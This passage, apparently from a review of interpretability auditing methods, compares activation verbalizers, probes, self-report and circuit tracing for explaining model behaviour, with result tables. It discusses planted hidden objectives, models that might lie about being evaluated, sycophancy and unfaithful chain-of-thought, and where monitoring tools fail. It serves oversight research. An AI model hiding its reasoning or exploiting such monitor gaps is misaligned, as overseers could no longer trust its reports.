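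Karvonen and colleagues asked the same kind of question about thousands of behaviours that arose naturally. For example, they gave Gemma-3-27B a short program in which a function called randomNum adds a minimum to a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values up to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 answers gave the limit as 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 answer in 30 contained the mistake, so the original names had caused it.

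They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it shifted the rate by at most 15. An agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call an activation-reading tool up to five times. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

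| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls or more token positions per call did not change the result for Opus.

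The NLA outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The agent saw an explicit statement of the cause for three of the 479 true claims. In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent with the NLA wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The agent with only the transcript had noticed the default and correctly concluded that changing it would make a difference.

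This result is compatible with the NLA's success in the reward-model audit. A model with a planted objective can have a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can notice that it doesn't belong. When Gemma misreads a program, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of many visible details mattered. Karvonen's group did not let agents change the prompt or the activations, because that would have revealed the answer, so the test doesn't show whether circuits or interventions would help. For these behaviours, though, an auditor can run the edited prompts. A full investigation of one behaviour this way costs one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

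Reasoning that a model doesn't write out is harder to check from the transcript. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, gave open models about 900 competition maths problems and required an immediate answer. They read an NLA description at the last token before the answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma-3-27B got 45 right. The description mentioned its answer in 84% of these cases, but made clear which of several numbers was the answer in only 42%. It contained something resembling a chain of reasoning in 16%. On the full set, Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and the descriptions convincingly explained two of them.

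Even these successes might be good guesses. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statement alone, and the best of ten reconstructed the activation as well as the real description did. In one of the two explained errors, the description showed Gemma looking for a Carmichael number, a non-prime that passes a common test for primes. Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. Hu and Greenblatt tested only open NLAs and think better reconstruction might help.

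### Asking the model or training a probe

The easiest alternative is to ask the model. Fraser-Taliente's group considered asking Opus whether a transcript came from an evaluation, but preferred NLAs because a model reading the whole transcript might work out something it had not noticed while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. The group did not report comparing the two methods.

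Small models have given poor answers to direct questions about their own behavior in the cases researchers have checked. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B posts about personal disputes, each followed by a user's opinion of who was in the wrong. When they asked whether its verdict would change without that opinion, it answered yes every time. After training on about 37,000 questions about the effects of prompt edits, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. Opus 4.8, which only read the transcript, answered yes in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively.

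A different model did equally well on the wider set of claims after training on the same data about Qwen, so Qwen was not drawing on special access to its own workings. This conflicts with what Li's group found for the same two models on a narrower test with hints, and Karvonen's group is unsure why. Either way, a developer can get useful answers about causes by training a model on experiments with prompts, without any tool for reading activations.

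Probes are a stronger alternative when the auditor knows what to look for. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, reports that a probe separated sycophantic answers from others with a score of 0.77 on the scale used in the table. That score is probably too high because the test used the probe's training data. An activation oracle scored only 0.55 at telling whether a model was about to answer A or B. Denamganaï's probes also detected the effects of hints that NLA descriptions left out.

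But nobody could have trained a probe for the invented Oxford study before knowing about it. An auditor should try a probe first for known risks such as sycophancy or awareness of tests, and use written descriptions to find other properties worth probing.

### What circuits have contributed

None of these comparisons gave an agent attribution graphs, so they do not show how many hidden behaviours circuit analysis would find by itself. So far, researchers have mostly used it to test explanations, as in the calculator case, or to trace behaviours that someone had already noticed, such as the harmful medical advice that ADAG traced.

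The broad method's best result depended on an earlier, narrower study of features and circuits. In that study, Lindsey's group had found the layer with a feature for reward-model bias, so Fraser-Taliente's group trained its NLA there. An NLA at a later layer did not name the motive.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used circuits to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. For each sentence of reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they traced a small attribution graph from a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. A trained network then compared the sequence of graphs with the model's representation of the sentences as written, and they treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The table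 compares this detector with a language model that judged the text. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Type of question | Accuracy, text judge | Accuracy, circuits | F1, text judge | F1, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | 69.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Algebra | 73.7% | 77.0% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Biology | 70.2% | 78.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% |

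The circuit detector did better than the judge on every set, though on three of the four the gain in F1 was less than five points. The detector had also been trained on labelled examples of the task, while the judge used a general rubric. People assigned the labels by applying fixed criteria to observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the labels don't directly record what the model computed. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four sets. Shen and colleagues traced only selected tokens, which cut peak memory by about half and made it possible to check whole chains of reasoning. The detector scores each chain for an auditor, but someone would still have to read the graphs to learn what the model had done instead of following its stated reasoning.
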